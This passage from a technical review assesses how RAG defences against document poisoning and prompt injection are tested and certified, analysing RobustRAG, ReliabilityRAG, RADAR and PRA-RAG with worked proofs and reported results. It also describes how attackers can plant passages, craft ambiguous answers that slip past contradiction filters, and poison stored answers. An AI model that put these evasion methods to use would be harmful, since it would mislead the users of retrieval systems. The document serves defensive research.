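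Testing the attack itself also helps. Athalye and colleagues list signs that an attack on an image classifier is faulty, such as a success rate that doesn't rise when the attacker is allowed to make larger changes. In RAG, a tester can switch the defence off and let planted documents fill all k places. ASR should then be close to 100%. If it isn't, the false claims may be too weak to test a defence, or the generator may be answering from memory, as Llama-3.1-8B apparently did behind TrustRAG when all five documents were false.

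Results should include the attack success rate (ASR), robust accuracy and the attacker's budget of planted documents, queries and computation. For a detector, Carlini and Wagner suggest reporting at least the share of attacks it catches when it wrongly flags 1% of natural inputs.

### How far RAG research complies

RAG researchers seem to do some adaptive testing, though it is hard to tell how much. For the survey *Protection Is Not One Event* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), 32 annotators read and coded 118 papers that propose a protection for RAG and measure its effect. Of these, 47 concern integrity, which covers poisoning, prompt injection and tracing answers to their sources. The annotators rated 51% of these 47 papers as low concern on adaptive testing, and 45% of them document an adaptive attack as one way the defence can fail. Across all 118 papers, 48 (41%) received the low-concern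 rating, including about a third of those outside the integrity group.

These figures depend on what "adaptive" means, which the survey never defines. The annotators' category was "Adaptive or robustness test", so a paper might have earned a good rating with a thorough robustness test that did not target the defence's decision rule. Liu and colleagues also call PoisonedRAG's white-box version an adaptive attack, and cite a miss rate of about 96% for a document detector tested against it. But that version uses no information about any detector, and it appeared before many of the defences in the survey, 56 of which date from 2026.

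Under the definition used here, running PoisonedRAG's white-box version against a new filter is a white-box test but not an adaptive one. The annotators applied this category consistently, agreeing on about 92% of papers, but the category is still broad, so the 51% probably overstates how many papers built an attack against their own defence. Measuring the overstatement would require recoding the papers.

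Even real adaptive tests are mostly run by the people who designed the defence. The annotators had some concern about the independence of the evaluation in 109 of the 118 papers and low concern in only one, because authors nearly always test their own defence against attacks they implemented themselves. It is perhaps unsurprising, then, that 108 papers report an improvement. Image research shows that such tests can miss weaknesses. The designers of one detector that Athalye and colleagues examined had tried and failed to break it, but it missed altered images made by someone who didn't know it existed, as long as the classifier mislabelled those images with high confidence.

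Few papers let the attacker adapt in the cryptographic sense, by learning from the system's replies. Only 11 of the 118 papers let the attacker choose later queries based on earlier answers. In 51 the attacker can send only one query, and in 25 none. An experiment on data theft by Liu and colleagues shows how much feedback can matter. They protected a system with a filter that removes any eight-word sequence copied from a protected document, and gave an automated attacker three queries. With Qwen3-8B as the generator, the attacker had recovered 3% of the hidden facts after one query and 48% after three. The experiment doesn't measure poisoning, but a poisoner who can query the system also gets feedback.

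### The objection from unlimited attackers

One objection to adaptive testing is that an attacker with enough documents, queries and time can defeat almost any defence. The worst-case ASR would then always be close to 100% and wouldn't distinguish good defences from bad ones. Athalye and colleagues point out that this happens with images, where no classifier keeps any accuracy if the attacker may change an image without limit.

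But the maximum is taken only over attacks that the threat model permits, and with a stated budget adaptive tests do tell defences apart. Of the nine defences at ICLR 2018, two withstood the new attacks. One was adversarial training, which builds the attacker's best reply into the training of the model. It chooses the model's parameters θ to achieve

minimum over θ of {average over images of [maximum over permitted changes of the model's error]}.

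Adversarial training searches for the change to each image that most increases the model's error, then adjusts the model to reduce its error on the changed image. On CIFAR-10, with the same limit on the size of the changes, a model trained this way kept 47% accuracy, while four of the broken defences kept between 0% and 9%. Adding thermometer encoding to adversarial training lowered accuracy to 30% under the new attack, although the encoding's designers had claimed 80% for the combination.

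A tester can also report how success changes with the attacker's budget. If V(b) is the worst-case ASR when the attacker may plant b documents, V(b) can't fall as b grows, and a useful defence keeps it low at larger values of b. An attacker who can eventually beat the defence may still need a larger budget to do so. In Carlini and Wagner's study, for example, evading the randomised detector on CIFAR-10 took changes about five times as large. They considered it the only one of the ten detectors that was not completely broken, even though people still could not see the changes.

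There is more disagreement about which limits on an attacker are fair. A defender can restrict who writes to the store and how often a user may query the system, so limits on documents and queries can describe real protection. But the defender can't control how much computation attackers run on their own machines. Athalye and colleagues consider it meaningless to cap an attack at, say, a few thousand steps. In their example, a defence that takes ten seconds to break is no more robust than one that takes one second. This seems right for small differences. Cryptography does rely on limits to computation, but it uses problems that would take far longer to solve than any attacker could wait, and no RAG filter in these studies comes with an argument that breaking it would take that long. A tester should therefore report how much computation the attack used, so that others can repeat it, but should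 not treat that amount as the most an attacker would use.

Stating the budget doesn't make tests by different people comparable. Two testers can have the same limits but unequal skill, and a defence that someone attacked for an afternoon may look better than one that experts studied for months. Carlini and Wagner attacked the randomised detector twice with the same knowledge of the defence and got opposite results. Benchmarks of published attacks avoid this problem. For adaptive tests, the best remedy is probably to let other people attack the defence, which requires its code. Seven of the ten detectors had no released code in 2017. RAG researchers do better, as Liu and colleagues' annotators did not rate the availability of code and data as a high concern for any of the 118 papers.

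## The case for proof, and how RobustRAG certifies an answer

The result of an adaptive test depends on the tester's skill, and someone may later find a better attack. A proof, by contrast, shows that no attack within a stated budget can succeed, including attacks that nobody has thought of yet and attacks by people who know everything about the system. With their defence RobustRAG, Xiang and colleagues can prove, for some questions, that a RAG system's answer stays correct whatever an attacker writes in a limited number of passages.

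### What a proof offers

*Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (Mangal, Leino and colleagues, 2023) defends certification for image classifiers and argues that it can end the cycle of new attacks and new defences. *Position* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2025) is much more critical of certification but agrees about this advantage. A certified defence rules out a whole family of attacks at once, whereas an ordinary defence responds to particular attacks, so an attacker only has to find one it doesn't cover.

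A proof also fits Kerckhoffs's principle. A defender can publish the algorithm, the thresholds and the prompts, because the proof holds even if the attacker knows them.

Proofs for image classifiers take a lot of computation. Mangal and colleagues note that deciding exactly whether a small change to an image can alter a neural network's output is NP-complete, and exact methods struggle with modern networks. Faster methods run the classifier on many noisy copies of each image, but they are still so slow that researchers typically test them on 1% of the validation images in ImageNet, a standard collection. Language models are larger still, and an attacker who plants text isn't limited to small changes, so analysing the model directly looks infeasible.

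RobustRAG limits how many of the model's outputs the attacker can affect, then combines the outputs by a rule simple enough to reason about. The proof is mostly counting and doesn't depend on how the model works internally, so it would apply to any language model that always gives the same output for the same input.

### Isolate, then aggregate

RobustRAG uses a strategy called isolate-then-aggregate. It runs the model on the same question k times, each time with only one of the k passages, and then combines the responses. If the attacker controls k' of the passages, at most k' responses can be corrupt, and the others are exactly what they would have been without the attack.

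In the main threat model, the attacker can insert up to k' passages into the top-k, with any text and at any rank. The attacker can't edit the honest passages or change their order. Xiang and colleagues focus on cases where k' is less than half of k.

Let P be the passages that the system retrieves for question q without an attack, and A(P, k') the set of all results that the attacker can turn them into. Let D(q, P') be the defended system's answer from passages P', g a reference answer, and M a rule that scores an answer against the reference. The system is τ-certifiably robust on q if

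M(D(q, P'), g) ≥ τ for every P' in A(P, k').

The answer's score never falls below τ, whatever the attacker plants within the budget. For questions with short answers, the score is 1 if the reference answer appears in the response and 0 if it doesn't. A τ of 1 therefore means the answer is always correct, and a τ of 0 means there is no guarantee. Certified accuracy is the average of τ over the test questions.

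The defender can't check this condition case by case, because A(P, k') is infinite. But if the rule for combining responses allows only a finite number of final answers, the defender can score each one and take the lowest score as τ. This makes the rule the most important part of RobustRAG.

### A worked vote

The simplest rule is a majority vote, which RobustRAG uses for multiple-choice questions. Suppose the question is which mountain is the highest, and k is 10. Without an attack, the ten passages, from the highest-ranked to the lowest, give these votes, where E is Everest and K is K2:

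E, E, E, K, E, E, abstain, E, K, E.

One passage doesn't help with the question, so the model abstains. Two others, perhaps about K2, lead it to the wrong answer without any attacker involved.

When the attacker inserts k' passages, the same number must drop out of the top k. The honest passages keep their order, so the ones that drop out are always the k' lowest-ranked. The first k − k' passages survive every attack, and the certificate uses only their votes. The attacker's best move is to cast all k' planted votes for the runner-up, but the runner-up still loses if the winner leads by more than k' votes.

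| k' | Votes that survive | Everest | K2 | Lead | Certified? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 9 | 6 | 2 | 4 | Yes |
| 2 | First 8 | 6 | 1 | 5 | Yes |
| 3 | First 7 | 5 | 1 | 4 | Yes |
| 4 | First 6 | 5 | 1 | 4 | No |

For k' = 3, an attacker can raise K2 from one vote to four, but Everest still has five. For k' = 4, K2 reaches five votes and ties with Everest. Whether the attack then succeeds depends on how the system breaks ties, so the rule gives no guarantee.

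The count should include only the first k − k' votes, because an attacker gains both by adding votes and by displacing them. Everest leads by seven to two across all ten votes, and a lead of five seems enough to withstand four planted passages, but those passages also push out two of Everest's votes, at ranks 8 and 10.

RobustRAG gives every vote the same weight, although a search engine's first result is usually more reliable than its tenth. *ReliabilityRAG* (2025) criticises earlier robust RAG frameworks for ignoring rank and reliability. It and *PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) are among several later works that obtain guarantees by other methods.

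### Keyword aggregation

Voting works poorly when the model answers in its own words, because "Everest" and "Mount Everest" would count as different candidates. For free-text answers, RobustRAG counts keywords:

1. The model answers the question from each passage separately, or says that it doesn't know. Let n be the number of responses that give an answer.
2. RobustRAG extracts the informative words and phrases from each of these responses. Each keyword counts once per response, so a planted passage that repeats a name ten times adds only one to its count.
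3. It keeps the keywords whose count reaches a threshold μ, the smaller of α × n and β. In the main tests with short answers, α was 0.3 and β was 3.
4. It sorts the remaining keywords alphabetically and gives them to the model with the question. The model's reply is the final answer.

In the last step, the model receives only a short list of keywords that several responses have in common, not the passages. Sorting the list prevents the attacker from influencing its order, so each set of keywords leads to exactly one answer.

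To certify a question, the defender again starts from the first k − k' responses and works out which keywords could be on the list under attack. The attacker can add at most k' to any keyword's count from these responses and can't lower it. Keywords whose count already reaches the threshold are therefore always kept, and those that fall short by more than k' are never kept. The attacker can decide whether each of the remaining keywords is kept.

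Suppose the ten responses in the mountain example are free text, k' is 1, and the only keywords are "Everest" and "K2". Eight of the first nine responses give an answer, six with "Everest" and two with "K2". If the planted passage also produces an answer, n is 9 and the threshold is 2.7. "Everest" always passes the threshold. "K2" needs one more mention, which the attacker can supply or withhold. A word that appears in none of the first nine responses can reach a count of only one, so the attacker can't introduce a new name, and the only possible lists are "Everest" alone and "Everest, K2". The defender runs the model on both, and the certificate is the lower of the two scores. If the model answers "K2" when given both names, the question isn't certified, even though "Everest" had three times as many mentions in the first nine responses.

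The attacker can also plant passages that make the model say it doesn't know, which keeps n, and perhaps the threshold, lower. The defender therefore repeats the check for every number of planted passages that produce an answer, from zero to k', and takes the lowest score.

The method needs a threshold higher than k'. If β is 3 and the attacker plants three passages with the same invented name, the name reaches the threshold, so the number of possible lists is no longer finite. A single planted passage can also be enough if few honest passages are useful. With α at 0.3 and only two honest responses that give an answer, the threshold is 0.9, so one planted mention reaches it. A higher threshold fixes this but also removes honest keywords. In an earlier version of the paper, Xiang and colleagues found that stricter thresholds could reduce accuracy from 59% to 52% when there was no attack.

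The number of lists doubles with each keyword the attacker controls. Xiang and colleagues say there are usually fewer than ten such keywords. When there are more than 15, which would require running the model on over 32,000 lists, they stop and record a score of zero.

### Decoding aggregation

RobustRAG's other method for free text works while the model is writing. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. RobustRAG computes these probabilities separately for each passage. It leaves out passages for which the model would almost certainly output "I don't know", then adds up each token's probabilities across the remaining passages. If the highest sum exceeds the second highest by more than a margin η, RobustRAG writes the token with the highest sum. Otherwise, it writes the no-retrieval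 token, which is the token the model would choose without any passages.

A probability lies between 0 and 1, so k' planted passages can add at most k' to any token's sum. Let A and B be the two highest sums from the honest passages that survive the attack. In the worst case, the planted passages add k' to B and nothing to A. There are four cases:

- If A − B is greater than η + k', RobustRAG always writes the top token.
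- If A − B is at most η + k' but greater than |η − k'|, it writes either the top token or the no-retrieval token. The attacker can influence which, but can't get any other token.
- If A − B is positive but at most η − k', it always writes the no-retrieval token.
- In any other case, the attacker might get a token of their choice, so the certification fails and the score is zero.

With η = 4 and k' = 1, for example, a lead above 5 guarantees the top token, a lead of 3 or less guarantees the no-retrieval token, and anything in between leaves both possible.

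To compute the certificate, RobustRAG applies these cases at each token of the response. It starts with an empty text and adds whichever token is possible next, continuing with both versions when two are possible. Unless the fourth case occurs, this produces a list of every response that an attacker could cause, and τ is the lowest score on that list.

For short answers, Xiang and colleagues set η to 0. The second and third cases then disappear, and the top token must lead by more than k' at every step. For biographies they used a larger η, because grammar and context determine many of the words in a long text, and the model can supply those without retrieval. If η is at least k', the fourth case never arises. But the number of possible texts can then grow quickly, since 20 steps with two options each would give over a million. In one of their two biography settings, which favoured accuracy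 when there is no attack, there were too many texts to check, so they estimated the certified score from a sample. This estimate isn't a proof, because the sample may miss the lowest-scoring text.

### Groups of passages and edited passages

When RobustRAG reads passages one at a time, it can miss answers that depend on facts from different passages. For example, one passage may say that a company bought its rival, and another may say who ran the rival. Xiang and colleagues restrict their tests to questions that need only one step and suggest splitting harder ones into simpler parts. In their revised paper, they also allow RobustRAG to read passages in groups. Six passages read in pairs make three groups, and one planted passage corrupts one of them.

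Grouping passages complicates the proof, because a planted passage pushes others down the list and changes which of them are read together. The defender therefore has to consider every position the planted passage could take. In the example, the six possible positions produce three different combinations of clean pairs, and the certificate is the lowest score among them. Grouping also lets the attacker spoil a larger share of the responses with the same number of planted passages. Ten passages in pairs give only five responses, and three planted passages can spoil three of them. The two remaining responses could never give an answer a lead of more than three votes.

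The proof also covers attackers who can edit honest passages, such as someone with an account on a wiki. Xiang and colleagues treat an edit as removing a passage from anywhere in the top-k and inserting another. The attacker can therefore replace the most helpful passages, whereas an insertion displaces only the lowest-ranked ones. In the mountain vote, an attacker who edits three passages that support Everest reduces its votes from seven to four and raises K2's from two to five, so K2 wins. With only two edits, Everest would still win, as it did after three insertions.

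### The experiments

Xiang and colleagues used 100 questions each from Natural Questions and RealtimeQA, with RealtimeQA in both multiple-choice and short-answer form, and 100 people for the biographies. They used the top ten passages from Google Search. The models were Mistral-7B, Llama-2-7B and GPT-3.5, all now at least two years old. The proof holds regardless of the model's age, but the share of questions it covers depends on how well the model answers from a single passage.

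The next table gives the certified accuracy that the revised RobustRAG paper reports for Mistral-7B when one of ten passages is planted or edited. The last column gives the same model's accuracy with no passages.

| Questions | Method | One passage planted | One passage edited | No retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RealtimeQA, multiple choice | Voting | 71% | 59% | 9% |
| RealtimeQA, short answer | Keywords | 38% | 28% | 8% |
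| RealtimeQA, short answer | Decoding | 37% | 23% | 8% |
| Natural Questions | Keywords | 26% | 20% | 30% |
| Natural Questions | Decoding | 29% | 13% | 30% |

The last column matters because a system that ignores its documents is perfectly robust to poisoned ones. Cullen and colleagues make a similar point about a classifier that gives every input the same label, which would be certified everywhere but useless. Since τ-robustness requires a correct answer, a system that ignores its documents counts as robust only on questions the model can answer from memory. RealtimeQA has few of these, and RobustRAG certifies more than four times as many. Its answers must come mostly from the passages, unlike the correct answers TrustRAG gave when all five of its documents were false.

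On Natural Questions, however, the model without documents answers as many questions correctly as RobustRAG is certified to answer with one planted passage, and more than it is certified to answer with one edited passage. The proof alone therefore gives no reason to prefer RobustRAG there, though it may still be the better system because it answers many more questions correctly when nobody attacks.

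With the same thresholds, the earlier version of the paper reported higher certified figures for keyword aggregation with Mistral-7B: 45% on RealtimeQA and 47% on Natural Questions. Certificates, and the figures calculated from them, hold only for one exact combination of model, prompts, passages and settings, so the difference doesn't contradict the proof.

Certified accuracy falls as k' grows. With three planted passages out of ten, the certificate still covers more than half of the multiple-choice questions, but with five it covers none, as expected when half the passages are false. Retrieving more passages helps, but much less beyond ten, because the extra passages rarely contain new information.

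Xiang and colleagues also ran two known attacks, prompt injection and false text in the style of PoisonedRAG. They planted one passage per question and repeated the malicious content inside it to make the attack stronger. The figures for GPT-3.5 with keyword aggregation are the same in both versions of the paper.

| Short-answer RealtimeQA, GPT-3.5 | No defence | RobustRAG |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without an attack | 65% | 56% |
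| Accuracy under prompt injection | 10% | 53% |
| ASR of prompt injection | 82% | 5% |
| Accuracy under false text | 52% | 52% |
| ASR of false text | 32% | 5% |
| Certified accuracy | 0% | 38% |

RobustRAG makes prompt injection much less successful. With Llama-2-7B, the undefended system gave the attacker's answer to 97% of the RealtimeQA questions, and RobustRAG reduced this to 7%. Across models and datasets, the attack success rate was over 90% in the worst cases without the defence, and about 10% or less in nearly all cases with it. The main exception was decoding aggregation with Llama-2-7B on Natural Questions, where prompt injection still succeeded 26% of the time.

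RobustRAG's results against false text are less favourable. It reduced the ASR from 32% to 5% but left accuracy unchanged, so on balance it replaced the attacker's answers with refusals or other wrong answers. Nine honest passages kept GPT-3.5 right about half of the time even without RobustRAG, and RobustRAG's lower accuracy on clean passages offset what it gained.

For the biographies, GPT-4 wrote a reference text from each person's Wikipedia page, and GPT-3.5 marked the responses out of 100. When GPT-3.5 also wrote the biographies, keyword aggregation scored 59 without an attack and had a certified score of 24. In the earlier version, Mistral-7B had a certified score of 51 with the more robust decoding setting, but scored 59 with no retrieval. Llama-2-7B knew less about these people and scored 20 without retrieval, and its certified scores were between 42 and 46 where Xiang and colleagues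 did the full computation. So here too, the certificate is most useful when the model needs the retrieved documents. The certified scores are lower bounds on the marks GPT-3.5 would give, so they are only as meaningful as those marks.

### The gap between certified and attacked accuracy

For GPT-3.5 on RealtimeQA, the certificate covers 38% of the questions, while 52% of the answers were correct under the more damaging of the two attacks. The true worst-case accuracy lies between these figures if the certificate holds, but the proof assumes a deterministic model. GPT-3.5 didn't offer deterministic output, so Xiang and colleagues averaged five runs. This makes the 38% closer to an estimate than the figures for the other two models, which they could run deterministically.

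Some of the gap probably comes from weak attacks. Both attacks push a false answer chosen in advance, regardless of what the honest passages say. An attacker who knew RobustRAG's rule could do better by looking for questions on which the honest responses already disagree. On those questions, repeating a mistake from an honest response once more could change the list of keywords. The certificate accounts for this attack without anyone having to run it, but the measured 52% doesn't reflect it.

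The rest of the gap arises because the proof is conservative. It leaves a question uncertified when the attacker can only force a tie, or when there are too many keywords to check. It also assumes that a planted passage, read without any legitimate passage to contradict it, can make the model return any combination of words. A real attacker may not have that much control. RobustRAG's certification is what Mangal and colleagues call incomplete, because it can fail to certify an input even when no successful attack exists. The two figures alone don't show which is further from the true accuracy under attack.

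### A certificate for a test set

To compute a certificate, the defender needs the correct answer and the passages that the system would retrieve without an attack. Both are available in a test, but when the system is in use, the retrieved passages may already include planted ones, and the operator doesn't know the correct answer. Xiang and colleagues therefore separate the algorithm that answers questions from the one that certifies the answers. Only the first runs when someone uses RobustRAG, so users don't receive a certificate with their answers.

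Mistral-7B's 38% on short-answer RealtimeQA means that, for 38 of 100 test questions, no single planted passage could have made the answer wrong. If the 100 questions are a random sample of similar ones, the true rate could be anywhere from about 29% to 48%. A user also can't tell from this figure whether the question they just asked is one of the certified kind.

Mangal and colleagues distinguish this use of certification, on a test set, from a check that a system runs on each live input, refusing to answer if the check fails. A system that answers by vote can run such a check. Suppose it counts seven votes for Everest and two for K2, and at most two of the ten passages are planted. In the worst case, both planted passages voted for Everest and displaced passages that would have voted for K2. Without the attack, Everest would still have won by five to four. The operator can therefore conclude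 that the attacker didn't change the outcome, without knowing the correct answer. But if the honest passages are wrong, a wrong answer can still pass the check.

Cullen and colleagues consider this the central misunderstanding about certification. An image certificate gives the distance to the nearest input that receives a different label, and even an image that an attacker has already altered can have a certificate. A certificate means that the classifier is right and will stay right only in academic tests, where the true label is known. The researchers worry that operators who hear the word "guaranteed" will leave out other protections. In RAG, the guarantee holds only if k' stays within a limit that the proof assumes but does not enforce.

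They also object that image certificates usually cover only small changes to the pixels, so an attacker can get around them by rotating the picture. This objection carries less weight for RobustRAG, because its certificate covers planted passages with any content, up to a limited number.

They also warn that certificates can help attackers by showing where attacks can and cannot succeed, and recommend giving only trusted users access to them. A poisoner could use a list of certified questions to see which targets one passage can't change. RobustRAG's proof already assumes an attacker who knows the model, the store and the algorithm, and so could work out the list. But a weaker attacker, who can only add pages to a public site, would learn something from it.

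## Later certificates and what each one assumes

RobustRAG's certificate covers the final answer, but the model must write it from a short list of keywords or from summed probabilities, which loses much of what the documents contain. *ReliabilityRAG* (NeurIPS 2025) reports that, on a biography task with GPT-4o-mini and no attack, RobustRAG scored 61 out of 100 for quality and undefended RAG scored 81. Later systems try to avoid this loss by selecting or combining documents before the model answers, and their proofs cover that earlier step rather than the answer.

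### An answer or a step on the way to it

Suppose a filter keeps five of ten retrieved documents, and a proof shows that the attacker planted none of the five. The model then reads nothing the attacker wrote, but it can still answer wrongly, because an honest document may be mistaken or the filter may have discarded the only document that contained the answer. Even a planted document that the filter removes can affect which honest documents are kept.

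A defender could extend such a proof to the answer by running the model on every clean set the filter might choose. With one planted document among ten, the nine honest ones form 126 sets of five, so this is feasible for a test question if the documents always appear in the same order. The extended proof would establish τ-robustness, the property RobustRAG certifies.

A proof about an averaged embedding guarantees less about the model's answer. It shows that the average can't move more than a certain distance, but infinitely many vectors lie within that distance, so the defender can't check the model's answer for each one. The size of the movement also doesn't reliably indicate whether the answer will change.

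### The largest set of documents that agree

ReliabilityRAG looks for the largest group of documents that don't contradict each other:

1. As in RobustRAG, the model answers from each document separately, and unhelpful documents drop out.
2. A natural language inference (NLI) model, which is a classifier trained to recognise when one statement contradicts another, compares every pair of answers.
3. If the NLI model puts the probability of a contradiction at 0.5 or more, ReliabilityRAG draws a line between the two documents. This produces the contradiction graph.
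4. ReliabilityRAG finds the largest set of documents with no line between any two of them, called the maximum independent set. If several sets are equally large, it prefers the one with the higher-ranked documents.
5. The model reads the full documents in that set and answers the question.

Step 4 checks every possible set. For 20 documents there are about a million, which takes milliseconds.

In the mountain example, four planted K2 passages led to a tie, so RobustRAG's vote gave no guarantee. ReliabilityRAG breaks the tie by choosing the set that contains the top search result. The attack therefore fails if the planted passages are at the bottom of the list and succeeds if one of them ranks first. This rule makes sense for web search, where search engine companies have spent two decades making it hard to push a page to the top.

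The main theorem lets the attacker replace any k' of the k documents with any text, as long as k' is at most k/5. Let m = k − k' be the number of honest documents. The NLI model wrongly sees a contradiction between two honest answers with probability at most ε₁, and misses one between an honest and a planted answer with probability at most ε₂. The theorem requires

ε₁ < μ/m and ε₂ < ((1 − μ)m − 1) / ((1 + δ)em),

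where e is about 2.718, μ is a constant between 0 and 1/2, and δ is a constant between 0 and 1. The probability that the maximum independent set contains a planted document then falls exponentially as k grows. With a perfect NLI model, the set consists of exactly the honest documents whenever k' is less than k/2.

These conditions are demanding. With ten documents, two of them planted, and μ = 1/4, ε₁ must be below 3% and ε₂ below 23%. With 100 documents and 20 planted, ε₁ must be below 0.3%, so a longer list needs a more accurate judge. The NLI model the researchers used scores about 91% on a standard test and 70% on a deliberately difficult one. These scores give little reason to think the conditions hold, though they don't measure ε₁ and ε₂ directly. The theorem also counts only relevant documents. If only four of ten are relevant, a single planted document among them is more than a fifth.

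The proof also assumes that the NLI model's errors are independent across pairs. Suppose nine honest documents agree, and the model misses a contradiction with a planted answer 30% of the time. If its errors are independent, it misses all nine contradictions about once in 50,000 cases. But an attacker can choose the wording of the planted answer, and wording that causes one miss will probably cause the other eight. The chance of missing all nine could then be close to 30%.

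The theorem may not apply to short lists, since k has to be at least 15 in the researchers' example. They therefore simulated 5,000 random graphs for each setting, with ε₁ at 5% and ε₂ at 20% or 40%. Planted documents almost never entered the largest set until they made up more than about three in ten, or seven in twenty. The simulations also drew each error independently.

With Mistral-7B on RealtimeQA and ten documents, ReliabilityRAG answered 70% of questions correctly without an attack. With one prompt injection, it answered 68% correctly when the injected document was ranked first and 60% when it was ranked tenth. RobustRAG scored 53% and 55% in the same two cases. The researchers suspect that Mistral gives more weight to text near the end of its input. If so, the injected document must sometimes have passed the filter, because its position could hardly matter otherwise. On biographies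 with GPT-4o-mini, ReliabilityRAG scored 80 without an attack and 78 or 79 with one, so it avoided nearly all of the loss that RobustRAG causes.

### Sampling from long lists

Checking every set is too slow for hundreds of documents, so ReliabilityRAG has a second version that samples documents instead. In each of 20 rounds, it draws two documents from a list of 50, favouring higher-ranked ones, and the model answers from that pair. ReliabilityRAG then builds the contradiction graph from the 20 answers.

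In the experiments, each document had 10% less weight than the one above it. The top document had about 10% of the total weight and the last, at rank 50, had about 0.06%, which gave it roughly a 2% chance of being drawn at all. An injection at rank 50 didn't change accuracy on RealtimeQA with any of the three models tested, because the system usually didn't draw the injected document. With Mistral-7B, an injection at rank 1 reduced accuracy from 72% to 54%.

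The theorem for this version depends on η, the planted documents' share of the total weight. If each of T rounds draws s documents, a round contains no planted document with probability p = (1 − η)ˢ. Suppose that the final step works whenever fewer than a fraction α of the rounds contain a planted document, and that p is greater than 1 − α. The probability that too many rounds contain one is then at most

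exp(−2T(p − (1 − α))²).

In the researchers' example, η is 0.1, s is 2, T is 20 and α is 1/2, which gives a success probability of at least 97.9%. But they prove that the independent set can withstand α = 1/2 only if the NLI model is perfect. With an imperfect model, their main theorem allows α only up to 1/5, and the calculation would need about 19,000 rounds rather than 20 to give the same bound.

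### A minimum cut with a memory

Chen, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *RADAR*, also use an NLI model to compare answers from separate documents, but they score the agreement between answers as well as the contradictions. Their system, presented at the ICML 2026 conference, labels each document 1 if it should be kept and 0 if it should be discarded, and looks for the labels with the lowest total cost:

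E(y) = sum over documents of [yᵢFᵢ + (1 − yᵢ)Sᵢ] + sum over pairs of Mᵢⱼ|yᵢ − yⱼ|.

Here yᵢ is the label of document i. Sᵢ is the penalty for discarding the document, which is higher if its answer agrees with many others and if the document ranks near the top. Fᵢ is the penalty for keeping it, which is higher if its answer contradicts answers that many documents share. Mᵢⱼ measures how much the answers from documents i and j agree, so keeping one of two documents that agree and discarding the other also adds a penalty.

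RADAR treats the documents as points in a network and finds the way to cut the network in two that has the lowest total penalty. Suppose three documents answer "Everest", "Everest" and "K2", and the NLI model makes each comparison with full confidence. Keeping the K2 document adds a penalty of 1, and discarding it adds none because no other document agrees with it. Keeping both Everest documents also adds no penalty, so RADAR keeps those two and discards the K2 document.

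Chen and colleagues describe this solution as exact, meaning the cut always finds the labels with the lowest cost. Planted text helps determine those costs, so exactness doesn't limit what an attacker can do. If a planted document leads the model to answer "Everest or K2", the NLI model may find no contradiction with "Everest". Keeping the document then adds no cost, and the exact solution may include it.

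Chen and colleagues tested this attack, taken from *ReliabilityRAG*, on RealtimeQA with DeepSeek as the generator. With 50 documents and the planted one at rank 1, attack success rose from 5% to 8%, and at other positions it rose by at most two points. Even when an ambiguous document passes the filter, it may not change the answer of a model that also receives several clear ones. They also replaced half of the NLI model's outputs at random. For an injection at rank 1 of ten, this raised attack success from 11% to 18%. But random errors are easier to tolerate than errors an attacker has chosen, because random errors don't all favour the same document.

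RADAR also has a version for questions whose answers change over time, such as who leads a company. When the system answers the same question again later, it adds its previous answer to the network as if it were another document. It estimates whether that answer is still correct from π, how well the earlier documents supported it, and L, how well the new ones do:

πL / (πL + (1 − π)(1 − L)).

If π is 0.8 and L is 0.3, the result is 0.63, so one batch of conflicting documents doesn't necessarily outweigh a well-supported answer. The system needs to store only about a kilobyte per question. But if an attacker succeeds once, the false answer becomes part of the evidence the next time.

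On 500 questions with changing answers and an injection at rank 1, RADAR was correct 64% of the time and gave the attacker's answer 18% of the time. ReliabilityRAG, which was also given all documents from earlier searches, was correct 54% of the time and gave the attacker's answer 43% of the time. The two systems' results were much closer when the injection was at lower ranks.

### Limiting how far an embedding can move

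PRA-RAG, by Tan and colleagues, doesn't need a contradiction judge. It works on embeddings of the retrieved texts:

1. It forms every possible subset of n texts from the k retrieved. In the main experiments k is 8 and n is 3, which gives 56 subsets.
2. It represents each subset by joining the embeddings of its texts into one long vector, and measures the distance between two subsets as the angle between their vectors.
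3. For each subset, it finds the smallest radius within which more than half of all subsets lie. It selects the subset with the smallest such radius.
4. It averages the embeddings of the texts in that subset, giving more weight to texts that resemble the question, and passes the average to the language model in place of the documents.

If the attacker can replace at most k' texts, the theorem limits the angle between the vectors selected with and without the attack. The proof uses the fact that any two groups of at least 29 of the 56 subsets share a subset, so the groups' centres can't be further apart than the sum of their radii. The exact method gives a limit of 2R, where the radius R must be large enough to cover a majority after any permitted attack. The faster method that Tan and colleagues use gives a limit of three times its own estimate of that radius.

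The theorem requires more than half of the subsets to be clean. Eight texts form 56 subsets of three. If one text is planted, 35 of these subsets are clean, but if two are planted, only 20 are, so the guarantee covers only one planted text. Tan and colleagues describe their main tests as 20% poisoning, but they round down to one text in eight. In another test they planted four texts among 20. With three texts per subset, 560 of the 1,140 subsets were clean, which is just under half, so the theorem does not apply.

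The limit is loose. One planted text can alter 21 of the 56 subsets, so the radius has to cover 50 of them to guarantee that it still covers a majority after the attack. With Mistral-7B on Natural Questions, the average limit under PoisonedRAG was 1.23 radians, or about 70 degrees. With Vicuna-7B on HotpotQA, it reached 134 degrees under the blocker attack. Two vectors at 90 degrees have a cosine similarity of zero, so this guarantee allows the embedding to change almost completely.

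Tan and colleagues also report a different limit for each attack, because their algorithm computes the radius from the poisoned list. A limit that held for every attack on a given clean list wouldn't depend on which attack someone ran. When there are more than 200 subsets, PRA-RAG computes the radius from a random sample of 200. Tan and colleagues prove that this radius is probably no larger than the true one, but a safety guarantee requires it to be no smaller, because a radius that is too small makes the limit too small. They acknowledge that they can't prove this in general and rely on tests in which the two radii were close.

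A limit on movement doesn't show that the selected subset is clean. To conclude that it is, Tan and colleagues assume in an appendix that most clean subsets lie close together and that every subset with a planted text lies outside their cluster. An attacker who can guess which embedding model the system uses could try to write a text that breaks this assumption. Their own comparison suggests that the assumption sometimes fails even without such an attempt. When they gave Mistral-7B the texts of the selected subset instead of the average, PoisonedRAG succeeded on 9% of Natural Questions targets, compared with 1% for the average. Some of those answers may have been ordinary mistakes, but others probably came from planted texts in the selected subset.

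Averaging seems to work well against published attacks. Without a defence, PoisonedRAG succeeded on 46% of the same questions and accuracy was 26%, compared with 62% for PRA-RAG. On HotpotQA, however, PRA-RAG's accuracy under attack was only 37%, while RobustRAG's was 56%. Tan and colleagues ran four published attacks but report none designed to target their own method.

### Outliers in an encoder's hidden states

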